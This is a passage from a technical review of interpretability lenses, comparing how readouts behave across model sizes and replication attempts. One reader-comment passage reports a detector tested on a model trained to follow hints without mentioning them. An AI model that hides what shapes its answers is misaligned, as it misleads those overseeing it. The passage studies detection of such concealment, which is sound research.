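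The result depends on which prompts exchange concepts. If all the prompts are about animals, a wrong concept such as "ant" may be relevant to the prompt about spiders, which makes the test too strict. If one prompt is about animals and the next is about tax law, any word on the right subject will do better than the shuffled concepts, so the test can't distinguish "spider" from "insect". Exchanging concepts only within a category reduces the second problem but makes the first worse. A significant result also applies to the search as a whole, so it doesn't confirm that the chosen layer is special.

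Publishing the score at every layer lets readers check the choice of layer. Szablewski and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures show that one submarine model goes from the least to the most readable between layers 14 and 15, which a table of best scores would have hidden. However, the figures cover only three of the 16 layers, so they don't show where the submarine signal begins to rise. A full curve doesn't correct for selection by itself, since a reader can pick its peak as easily as the author can. Plotting the shuffled scores beside it shows how high a peak chance alone would produce.

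## How readout quality changes with model size

Researchers usually develop these methods on one or two models, so anyone moving to a larger model has to guess whether the same layers and lens will still work. Size could change where the readable band lies, how accurate the readouts are, and which lens is better, and these can change independently. Suppose the J-lens finds 50% of the hidden concepts in a small model and 80% in a large one, while the logit lens finds 30% and 65%. Both lenses have improved, but the J-lens's lead has fallen from 20 points to 15.

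### Where the band lies

Gong and colleagues' bands started at 12–15% of the depth in four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and at 42% in Llama-3.3-70B, but one large model isn't enough to show that size caused the difference. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) looked for a band common to four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish chat models. Each prompt asked in Polish who a named athlete was. Of the 126 names, 42 belonged to famous athletes, 42 belonged to obscure ones, and Brzezinka invented the other 42.

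At the last token of each prompt, Brzezinka calculated the entropy of the logit-lens readout at every layer and used AUROC to score how well it separated the famous names from the invented ones. AUROC is the probability that entropy ranks a random famous name and a random invented one in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Each model's band consisted of the layers with an AUROC of at least 90% of that model's best.

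For logit-lens entropy, the four bands overlapped at 58–68% of the depth. The bands for a linear probe overlapped at 34–100%, and those for attention entropy (how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens) overlapped only at 74%. Of two measures of how evenly a layer's neurons share the activity, one had a common band at 48–77% and the other had none. The effective rank of the prompt's states, a measure of how many dimensions they span, also had no common band.

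The table compares the logit-lens results with the best linear probe and with the entropy of the model's actual output for the first answer token, all on the same names. The last column counts the famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct.

| Bielik model | Layers | Logit lens, best score | Best layer | Probe, best score | Output entropy | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
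| 1.5B | 32 | 0.722 | 32 (100%) | 0.991 | 0.725 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 60 | 0.937 | 35 (58%) | 1.000 | 0.718 | 2 of 42 |
| 7B | 40 | 0.983 | 27 (68%) | 0.990 | 0.681 | 10 of 42 |
| 11B | 50 | 0.977 | 19 (38%) | 0.997 | 0.830 | 19 of 42 |

The common band is a poor rule for choosing a layer because it misses the best layer in both the smallest and the largest model. The 90% threshold is also loose for the smallest model. It admits layers that score 0.65, which is only about two-thirds as far above chance as the best layer's score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and picked the best layer each time, the neuron measures and the probe still averaged about 0.65. Part of the 1.5B model's band could therefore be noise, and the overlap depends on the other three models.

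Entropy also doesn't depend on which words are in the readout. A layer's readout can have lower entropy for famous athletes than for invented ones without containing anything true about them, so this band may differ from the one where intermediate concepts are readable.

### Whether the transitions get sharper

Size might make the edges of a band sharper without moving them, which would make the band easier to locate. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, made a related prediction before collecting any data: within a model family, information should become readable more abruptly as the parameter count grows. The test used linear probes instead of logit lenses. Rahbar trained them at every layer on language tasks, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and masked between none and all of the input tokens. An S-shaped curve then described how accuracy rose with the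 layer $\ell$:

$$f(\ell)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise and $\beta$ is its steepness. The table shows the average $\beta$ for each model. Mamba language models do not use attention.

| Model | Parameters | Steepness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 105 | 37–166 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 148 | 86–211 |
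| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 135 | 50–193 |
| Pythia | 70M | 60 | 32–102 |
| Pythia | 410M | 173 | 104–252 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 176 | 76–254 |
| Pythia | 6.9B | 158 | 95–225 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6B | 204 | 87–235 |
| Gemma 2 | 9.2B | 184 | 91–270 |
| Mamba | 1.4B | 111 | 29–204 |
| Mamba | 2.8B | 79 | 37–157 |

Steepness didn't rise consistently with size in any family, so the data did not confirm the prediction. Rahbar sees a peak at medium sizes followed by a decline, and suggests that larger models spread the same information over more layers, but the intervals are too wide to support that pattern. Within a family, the only increase where the intervals don't overlap is from Pythia 70M to 410M. Gemma and Mamba have only two sizes each, which is too few to show a peak.

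The measure may also be too coarse to test the prediction. Accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over $4.39/\beta$ units of depth. With the transformers' average steepness of 130, that is 0.03 layers if $\ell$ counts layers, or 3.4% of the depth if $\ell$ runs from 0 to 1, which is about one layer in a 32-layer model. In either case, the rise is hardly wider than the gap between neighboring measurements, so the data can't show how steep it is. Another 23% of the fits hit the maximum steepness of 300, mostly on inputs with at least 80% of the tokens masked.

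Shuffling the labels as a control reduced the average steepness from 113 to 12. This is good evidence that the curves reflect real linguistic information, but it doesn't make the differences between sizes more precise.

### Whether the readouts become more accurate

In the Bielik models, the logit lens separates famous from invented names much better at larger sizes, with the score rising from 0.72 to about 0.98. A linear probe reached 0.99 on the smallest model, so that model already had the information. But its best logit-lens layer was the last one, where the lens returns the model's output, so reading intermediate layers gave no improvement. In the three larger models, reading intermediate layers scored 0.15 to 0.30 higher than reading the output.

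One explanation is that the unembedding decodes the middle layers of larger models better. Another is that larger models have learned more about the famous athletes. A model can recognize a name without having learned what the person did, and the 1.5B model answered correctly about none of them. If a larger model is computing an answer it has learned, its readouts should be more certain for famous names, even if the lens decodes its middle layers no better.

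Other differences between the models make the trend harder to attribute to size. The 1.5B and 4.5B models share a tokenizer, so the large gain between them can't be due to the tokenizer, but the 4.5B model has nearly twice as many layers. The 7B and 11B models use a different tokenizer, which splits a famous name into about six tokens on average instead of three. The 7B model's developers made it by removing parts of a larger Bielik model and training the rest to imitate the original. With only 84 names per comparison, the difference between 0.983 and 0.977 is too small to be meaningful.

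The probe's near-perfect scores may also be specific to Bielik. Brzezinka ran the same prompts on two sizes of Google's Gemma-4, adding cities, writers and musicians. The probe averaged 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one. Both models did worst on athletes and musicians, the categories whose famous names were least familiar outside Poland.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of model sizes, using human reading data as the standard. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. The corresponding measure for a model is *surprisal*, $-\log p(\text{word}\mid\text{context})$, which is high for words to which the model assigns low probability. The researchers calculated surprisal from the logit-lens readout at every layer of 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters.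 They then measured how much adding this surprisal improved a regression that already included word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words.

Earlier work found that larger models often predict reading times worse than small ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues found the same mixed pattern when they used surprisal from the last layer. When they used each model's best layer instead, larger models predicted the human data as well as smaller ones or better, on average across the data sets. Larger models still tended to do worse on one data set for the maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words. In tests of multilingual models on eye-tracking data from 13 languages, larger models also tended to do worse in several of the languages.

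The tuned lens gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. The table shows the average improvement in the regression's fit (log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000) for each fifth of the model's depth. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

| Human data | Lens | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | logit | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
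| | tuned | 16.9 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | logit | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| | tuned | 9.7 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| N400, UCL corpus | logit | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| | tuned | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

Both lenses work best in early layers for reading times and in late layers for the maze task. On the UCL brain data, however, the logit lens works best in the first fifth of the network and the tuned lens in the last fifth. Part of this difference could come from the models, because tuned lenses were available for only 14 of the 21, and the three largest models were among those without one.

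Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. These cruder predictions may match reading times because people also make limited use of context when they read. Large models therefore contain layers with humanlike predictions, but a readout can match human reading better without describing the model's state more accurately or revealing an intermediate concept.

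Using each model's best layer also favors deeper models, because picking the highest score from more layers inflates it more. The models had between 6 and 64 layers. If errors were independent across layers, the best score would be inflated by an average of about 1.3 standard deviations with 6 layers and 2.3 with 64. Correlation between layers should narrow this gap.

Selection can't fully explain the good scores, because they weren't confined to a few layers. On five sets of reading data, 73–94% of the layers in GPT-2 XL and the larger OPT models beat the best last-layer score in their family. For Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, the share ranged from 0% to 85%. Model family evidently matters a great deal, as well as size.

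The most relevant evidence on intermediate concepts comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares Claude models of different sizes on the test in which the model thinks about one thing while copying an unrelated sentence. Gurnee and colleagues asked the models to think of a member of a category or to work out an expression such as 3² − 2. A trial counted as a success if the right word ranked first in the J-lens readout at any layer and position. In a third task, the models silently counted the characters in a line of text, and the score was the share of top-ranked numbers that were correct.

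When models were told to think about the target, success tended to increase with model size. Since the paper samples 25 layers from each model, larger models shouldn't have benefited from having more layers to search.

Still, the test score depends on both the model and the lens. A larger Claude model may follow the instruction more reliably or be better at arithmetic, which would put the right word in its layers more often. The score also depends on wording. On the counting task, Opus 4.5 scored between 14% and 56% depending on how the researchers phrased the request. The earlier swap experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Swapping a hidden concept changed the answer less often in Haiku 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, but the models may also differ in how they solve the questions.

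### Whether the better lens changes

*JLence*, one person's repository, reimplements the J-lens from a written description and tests it on a laptop with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B and Gemma-2-2b and 9b. Its results suggest that the better lens depends on model size. The comparison uses next-token agreement, the share of positions where a lens's top word matches the model's prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens did better in the middle and later layers, with 10.7% agreement at layer 19 of 28, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens scored 11–14% at layers 19 to 26 and the logit lens 6–8%, but the logit lens did better closer to the output.

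Since the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, its lead on this score at 7B doesn't show that it has become better at finding concepts.

The repository's other comparison gives the opposite result for the small model. Its author gave all four models a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and tracked the rank of "Paris". The ranks in the table start at 0.

| Model | Layers | "Paris" with the J-lens | "Paris" with the logit lens, middle layers | Logit lens finds it from |
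|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26 | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 42 | 0 at layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 |

"Paris" appears much earlier with the J-lens in every model, including the 1.5B model, where the J-lens did worse on next-token agreement. Within Qwen, the smaller model also ranks "Paris" better in early layers. But this is only one prompt, and "Eiffel Tower" is so closely associated with "Paris" that an early readout doesn't necessarily mean the model computed "France" first.

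The J-lens also outperforms the logit lens in stronger comparisons on small models. In the tutorial on Qwen3.5-0.8B, it did better on all six hidden-concept tasks. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous content in the top 20 tokens of safety-trained models, compared the lenses at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The J-lens showed a larger difference between two safety-trained models at every size, and all the confidence intervals for its advantage excluded zero. Both lenses used the same states, layers and labeling rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of the J-lens matrix well.

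A larger difference between models doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate readout. The difference also depended on where the matrix came from. When both models used one matrix from a raw checkpoint of the same size, the difference grew by another 0.024 at 0.5B, 0.181 at 4B and 0.141 at 7B. Apart from the contrary result in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, there is little evidence here that the logit lens is the better choice for small models, except for predicting the next token.

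*JLence* also reports an attempt to reproduce *selectivity*, the finding that J-lens directions matter much more for some of Claude's abilities than for others. Suppressing them leaves Claude fluent but makes complex reasoning harder. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, removing 40 leading J-lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions reduced it by almost as much, 31.8%. Routine abilities fell by 17.4% when the J-lens directions were removed and by 42.9% when random ones were removed. Tests on the two Qwen models showed no selective effect either.

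Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also had a broader effect than in Claude. It changed the models' answer about the language of a passage, as intended, but also made them continue the passage in French. Swapping "France" for "China" should not have affected answers to questions about Germany. It did not affect them in Qwen2.5-7B, but it disrupted them in Qwen2.5-1.5B and changed "Berlin" to "Beijing" in Gemma-2-9b.

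The author concludes that selectivity requires a much larger model. That may be right, but a selective effect might also be missing because the directions are inaccurate. To fit the 9B experiment into the laptop's memory, the author had to estimate the matrix from only about 128 tokens of text, a thousandth of Anthropic's default. Anthropic also breaks each state into a small set of J-lens vectors with a more careful fitting procedure than the repository uses.

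### Separating size from everything else

The two Qwen2.5 models have the same number of layers, so depth can't explain why their results differ. The difference may come from their unembeddings. The 1.5B model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final states into scores (*tied*), while the 7B model uses a separate matrix for each (*untied*). In a tied model, each token's vector starts along its own row of $W_U$, which could keep the early layers closer to output coordinates and help the logit lens. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9b is also tied and the J-lens still beats the logit lens in its middle layers.

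Parameter count combines the effects of width and depth, which may oppose each other in the middle of the network. Random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.026 with 1,536 dimensions and 0.016 with 4,096. A wider model can therefore keep unrelated tokens further apart, which should reduce interference between their scores. A deeper model may have worse readouts in its middle layers, because the J-lens has to approximate more layers with a single matrix.

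Models from different families also differ in training data and vocabulary. Vocabulary size changes what a rank means, since the top 100 tokens are about 0.07% of Qwen2.5's vocabulary but 0.04% of Gemma 2's. On difficult tasks, a small model may fail to work out the intermediate concept, in which case no lens can find it. The larger model will then seem to have better readouts simply because it can do the task.

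Pythia offers some of the cleanest existing pairs for comparing model sizes. EleutherAI trained all the sizes on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer, and the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers. Tuned lenses already exist for both, but these models can answer only easy questions. Qwen3.5-4B and 9B are more capable, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* lists lenses for 30 layers of each, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Before using this pair, a researcher would need to check whether the two models' unembeddings and training data match.

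A comparison that isolates width could then work as follows:

1. Fit each lens on the same texts for both models, then refit it on twice as much text. If the scores are still rising, the wider model may need more data. A 4,096-dimensional J-lens matrix has 2.56 times as many entries as a 2,560-dimensional one.
2. Use questions that both models answer correctly, with intermediate concepts that are single tokens. Analyze the harder questions separately, because the shared ones may be unusually easy for the larger model.
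3. Choose each model's band from separate text, but record the scores at every layer. A change in the band's position then won't look like a change in accuracy.
4. Search the same number of layers and positions in both models, and repeat the search with shuffled concepts to measure how many matches occur by chance.

If $J$ and $G$ are the scores of the J-lens and the logit lens, the change in the J-lens's lead is

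$$\Delta = (J_{\text{large}}-G_{\text{large}})-(J_{\text{small}}-G_{\text{small}}).$$

In the example with 50% and 30% in the small model and 80% and 65% in the large one, $\Delta$ is −5 points. Resampling the questions gives a confidence interval for $\Delta$, but the interval doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. Measuring those differences requires several models of each size, trained from different random starting weights. Comparing models of equal width and different depths would show whether depth itself has an effect.

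## What replication attempts found

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers have to repeat Anthropic's J-lens experiments on open models. A different result could therefore come from the model, the way they fitted the lens or the test they chose. The two best-known attempts seem to contradict each other. One reproduced many of the findings on a large Qwen model, and the other found the J-lens worse than the plain logit lens at nearly every layer of GPT-2.

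### Qwen3.6-27B

Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia describe the broader replication attempt in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. Anthropic asked Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, for the review and shared a draft of its paper in advance. In the collection that also includes comments by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Anthropic calls the work an independent replication of some of its findings.

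The group fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, where the states were unusually large, and computed the Jacobians to the second-to-last layer.

The replicators wrote new test questions that Qwen could handle, but did little to refine them. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank (one divided by the mean reciprocal rank) and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They compared the J-lens's results for the English word with three baselines: the logit lens, the J-lens on the Chinese word for the same concept, and the J-lens on the answer itself.

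| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | weak positive effect |
| Thinking about a concept while copying other text | moderate success |
| CKA blocks | somewhat similar, but less clean |
| Multilingual concepts, readout and swap | replicated |
| Correct spelling behind a typo | replicated |
| Idea evoked by a passage (association) | poor scores, judged a success |
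| Linking fact in a multihop question | weak effect, and swapping the answer did better |
| Planned rhyme in a poem | failed |
| Partial result in arithmetic | failed |

The association result depends on a judgment made after scoring. Each passage had only one accepted word. When the group read examples, they found that related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. This is a reasonable defense, because a passage about a celebrity could evoke "fame" or "famous" equally well. But a second test with several accepted words, fixed in advance, would be stronger evidence.

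The most important disagreement with Anthropic's findings is the multihop result. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, but in Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs like "France" and "Paris", whose directions may be closely related, so that swapping one also changes the other. The Qwen result therefore doesn't show that the model skips the intermediate step, but it doesn't replicate the causal claim either.

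Nanda says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by the group or to a weaker model. Weakness alone probably doesn't explain the arithmetic failure, because in *The Jacobian lens* the J-lens clearly beat the logit lens on Anthropic's own arithmetic prompts in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the group's model. The two tests used different questions and scores, so the outcomes probably differ more because of the tests than because of Qwen. On poetry, neither lens read much in the small model either.

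No replication on Qwen3.6-27B has yet produced three blocks as clean as those Anthropic described in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda saw four or five bands in the CKA heatmap, two or three of them overlapping within the workspace range. *R-lens*, the post that introduced the R-lens, also reports four or five bands for the J-lens on this model, but only two or three for the R-lens. Both lenses read the same states, so at least some of the boundaries depend on how one estimates the matrix. axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* cites the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel as saying that open models show no clear three-part structure when one runs Anthropic's code on them, but this account is second-hand and doesn't name the models.

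The group also tried Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using a lens fitted on only four prompts. The trial is good evidence that fitting a lens at this size is practical. The lens did reasonably well on their tests, but they didn't check it thoroughly, so the trial is weak evidence about how good the readouts are.

Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and the group unexpectedly found these tokens in the readouts of puns, crossword clues and lines of verse whose genre was still unclear. Subtracting extra amounts of the tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, but only removing the directions had little effect. The group chose the prompts by hand and calls the finding preliminary. Still, it shows one way that two models with similar content can give different readouts,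 since a model without such a token could show only fragments of the phrase.

### GPT-2 small and medium

A self-described beginner with an Intel Mac carried out the failed GPT-2 replication, rewriting Anthropic's method to run without a GPU. In tests of the code, replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, and the computed slopes matched the effect of nudging the network's states, with a largest relative error of 0.00000084. An elementary coding mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

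The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at 60 positions in text that the author hadn't used for fitting. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The token's median rank under the J-lens was in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while its median rank under the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the author says the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks reported for that layer slightly favor the logit lens, at 220 versus 221 for the J-lens.

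A second test asked for the tokens one to five places further on, read from layer 9 of the small model. The J-lens's loss was 8 to 9 nats higher at every distance. (A gap of 8 nats means that the correct token's probability was about 3,000 times lower.)

The author then tried to make the result go away:

- **More data.** Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. The J-lens still lost at all 11 layers, with ranks that started at 11,184 and reached single digits only at the last one.
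- **Word frequency.** The constant that GPT-2's final normalization adds to each token's score had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it moved the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still lost everywhere.
- **Thresholding.** Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ let the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top word was one of just nine tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas. The surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.
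- **Skipped tokens.** Skipping 0, 16 or 32 tokens at the start of each sequence gave average early-layer ranks of 8,320, 1,937 and 408. That is a twentyfold improvement, yet the J-lens lost at all 11 layers each time.

A researcher who looked only at the ranks would have reported the thresholded lens as a success.

The author also says that the gap grew with model size, which would be odd if the J-lens's advantage emerged in larger models. For future tokens, however, the published losses show that the gap shrank at every distance. It was 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small and 5.0 to 7.3 nats in GPT-2 medium. The gap also varied differently with distance in the medium model, growing over the first three distances and then leveling off.

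### How much the GPT-2 failure shows

The main result does not directly test Anthropic's claim that the J-lens corrects for changes between layers, although the author treats it as if it does. The J-lens is not supposed to be better at predicting the next token, and in Claude too, it matched the final output worst of the three lenses. This fits Ostrow and colleagues' theory, because averaging over later positions removes the fast-changing effects that the next token depends on.

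The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where it works far better than on GPT-Neo or BLOOM. If there is little drift to correct, errors in the fitted matrix can easily outweigh the benefit of the correction.

The logit lens also looks less successful under the frequency test. Removing the constant worsens the first-layer rank from 43 to 910, so most of the apparent early success depended on the constant. Some decline is inevitable, because the model's actual predictions include the constant and are often common words. A rank of 910 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the early state carries some information about the next token.

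After the same subtraction, the J-lens did worse than chance on GPT-2. It ranked the right token at 40,992 out of 50,257, whereas a random ranking would put it at about 25,000 on average, so the part of the readout that depends on the text was lowering the right token's rank.

The future-token test is closer to the J-lens's purpose and suggests the same. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats. The J-lens's loss was 8 nats higher than the logit lens's, so it could match or beat a uniform guess only if the logit lens's loss were 2.8 nats or less. That would mean a typical probability of at least 6% for the exact token up to five places ahead, which is implausible for a middle layer on ordinary text. The J-lens therefore probably did worse than a uniform guess, which requires assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

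Even so, a fairer test would measure whether related words appear anywhere in the rest of the passage. The J-lens averages effects over all later positions in a prompt, not only the next five, and a persistent concept such as "ocean" is little help in predicting the exact word three positions ahead. Loss also penalizes misplaced confidence, which a ranking would ignore.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis with released notebooks, describes a second attempt on GPT-2 medium. It fitted the lens on 100 prompts and skipped the first 16 tokens. The raw J-lens also predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens. The analysis attributes this to a few dominant directions in the fitted matrix, which amplified their input about ten times as much as the ordinary path through the residual stream and favored grammar and punctuation over content.

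Suppose a state has 0.3 along a punctuation direction and 1 along a content direction. The logit lens puts content first. If the Jacobian multiplies the punctuation part by 10 and leaves the other unchanged, the corrected state is (3, 1), and punctuation comes first. The analysis proposes adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$J'_\ell = J_\ell + \lambda I.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the multipliers become 20 and 11, so the state becomes (6, 11) and content is back on top.

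This adjustment helped at every layer, but part of the improvement is guaranteed. As $\lambda$ grows, the identity dominates the Jacobian, and after normalization the readout approaches the plain logit lens. The adjusted lens must therefore outscore the logit lens to show that the Jacobian contributed anything. The analysis reports that it did so at layer 12, scoring 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275. This small lead comes from one model and one measure, and it needs confirmation on prompts not used to choose $\lambda$. The explanation that a few directions dominate is more persuasive than the evidence for the fix, because it fits the outlier dimensions and the large effect of skipping early tokens in the first attempt.

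### Hidden concepts in small models

*Small models have a global workspace* reports a more suitable test of both sizes of GPT-2, along with three Qwen3 models. The author fitted lenses on 100 Wikipedia texts per model using Anthropic's unmodified code, and wrote down the tests and thresholds before collecting most of the data. Answering each of the 90 questions required a linking fact that the question didn't state. The author checked whether that fact was readable in the middle third of the network and whether swapping it changed the answer.

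| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 8 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Linking fact readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| Swap puts the new answer first | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |
| Swap puts it in the top five | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 8 | 20 of 28 | 27 of 37 |
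| Variance along top lens directions, relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.00 |

The linking fact was about as readable in GPT-2 (13 of 22 cases) as in Qwen3 (47 of 73). Swaps worked in 32 of 73 cases in Qwen3 and in none of the 22 in GPT-2. If GPT-2's true success rate were as low as Qwen3-0.6B's 38%, zero successes in 22 cases would happen about once in 30,000 tries, so the difference between the families is real despite the small counts. The base model's result shows that swaps can work without instruction tuning.

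The replication concludes that modern pretraining matters and parameter count doesn't. The claim about parameter count is too strong, because the largest GPT-2 tested (355 million parameters) is smaller than the smallest Qwen3 (600 million), and the data can't rule out a threshold between those sizes. Testing GPT-2 XL, whose 1.5 billion parameters put it within the Qwen3 size range, would settle the question with little compute.

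The author also treats GPT-2 as a negative control, a model where the tests correctly find nothing. But the other two attempts suggest that the swaps may have failed because a few outlier directions distort GPT-2's Jacobian. The lens's directions would then be partly wrong, and swaps along them would fail even if the model did use the linking fact. Repeating the swaps with the adjusted matrix, or with logit-lens directions, would help distinguish these explanations. The study also has no shuffled-concept control for readability, so some of GPT-2's 13 readable facts may be chance hits.

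### Other models and other tasks

Two further tests compare the lenses directly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched for suppressed answers, which appear in a layer's readout but not in the output, in Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. The J-lens found slightly more of them than the logit lens in every part of the network, including 25 against 21 at 61–94% of the depth. The lenses differed on only four prompts in that range, all in the J-lens's favor. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either lens, all four would favor the same one an eighth of the time, so this is only weak support for Anthropic's ranking. From 64% of the depth onward, the two readouts were nearly the same.

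Zahedi and colleagues found much larger differences between the lenses in Gemma-3-4B-it, but only on some tasks. They gave the model five worked examples and a word, such as a country whose capital it had to name, and then swapped that word's direction for another word's. At the best layer for the J-lens, the swap produced the new answer in 73% of country–capital pairs and 45% of product–company pairs. With logit-lens directions at the same layers, it did so in 2% and 16%. On antonyms and English–French translation, the swap worked in no more than 7% of cases with either lens.

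The model could use the information in those cases, because copying the word's whole state from another prompt worked 80–88% of the time, but the J-lens failed to identify the word. At a country's own token, it ranked the country first or second from layer 1 on, but it ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts preserves what a word does consistently, which suits names better than a word like "flat", which has 24 senses. Researchers who happened to test antonyms in a replication would have concluded that J-lens swaps don't work.

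The comparison also reverses when the edit is meant to make the model output a chosen word at the last token. Pushing that token's state along the logit-lens direction worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onward, whereas the J-lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22–30. The logit lens was also better for the immediate output in GPT-2 and Claude.

A reader's comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a preregistered test of whether the lens is useful in practice. The commenter applied a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model trained to follow hints without mentioning them. On new data, a detector based on the lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-count method scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin set in advance. On control texts without a hidden hint, the detector scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance. If chance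 is 0.5 on this scale, the reported interval of 0.532–0.659 lies just above it, so the detector may be responding partly to something other than hidden hints.

### Why the attempts disagree

The table lists the choices behind the main attempts, with Anthropic's as the reference. A dash means that the write-up doesn't specify the setting.

| Attempt and model | Fitting text | Tokens skipped | Target layer | Layers read | Score | Task |
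|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 prompts | 16 | second-to-last | 38–92% for the workspace | best rank, swaps | six hidden-concept tasks |
| Nanda, Blank and Bhatia, Qwen3.6-27B | 25 prompts | 4 | second-to-last | several overlapping bands | harmonic mean rank, answer probability | rewritten for the model, perhaps too easy |
| Failed replication, GPT-2 small and medium | 30 or 150 sequences | 0, 16 or 32 | final | all but the last | rank of next token, loss on later ones | ordinary text |
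| *Anthropic's J-Lens*, GPT-2 medium | 100 prompts | 16 | final | several depths | match to next token | ordinary text |
| *Small models have a global workspace*, GPT-2 and Qwen3 | 100 texts | — | — | middle third | readable or not, swaps | hard, 8–41% answered correctly |
| *The Jacobian lens*, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 prompts | — | final | layers 1–23 of 24 | best rank | Anthropic's tasks, some too hard |
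| *JLence*, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 | as little as 128 tokens | — | final | layers 9–19 of 28 for swaps | next-token agreement, rank of "Paris" | ordinary text, a few prompts |
| Zahedi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B-it | published lens | — | — | every layer | swaps | only questions answered correctly |

The choice of score explains more of the disagreement between replications than any other factor. The J-lens does worse than the logit lens in both GPT-2 tests of next-token prediction, and no better on the smallest model in *JLence* by that measure. It mostly does better in tests for a hidden concept, even in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, where its advantage was concentrated in the middle layers. At layer 17 of 24, where the advantage peaked, the J-lens ranked 60% of hidden concepts higher than the logit lens did, compared with 16% in the early layers. Averaging over all layers would have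 shown a much smaller difference.

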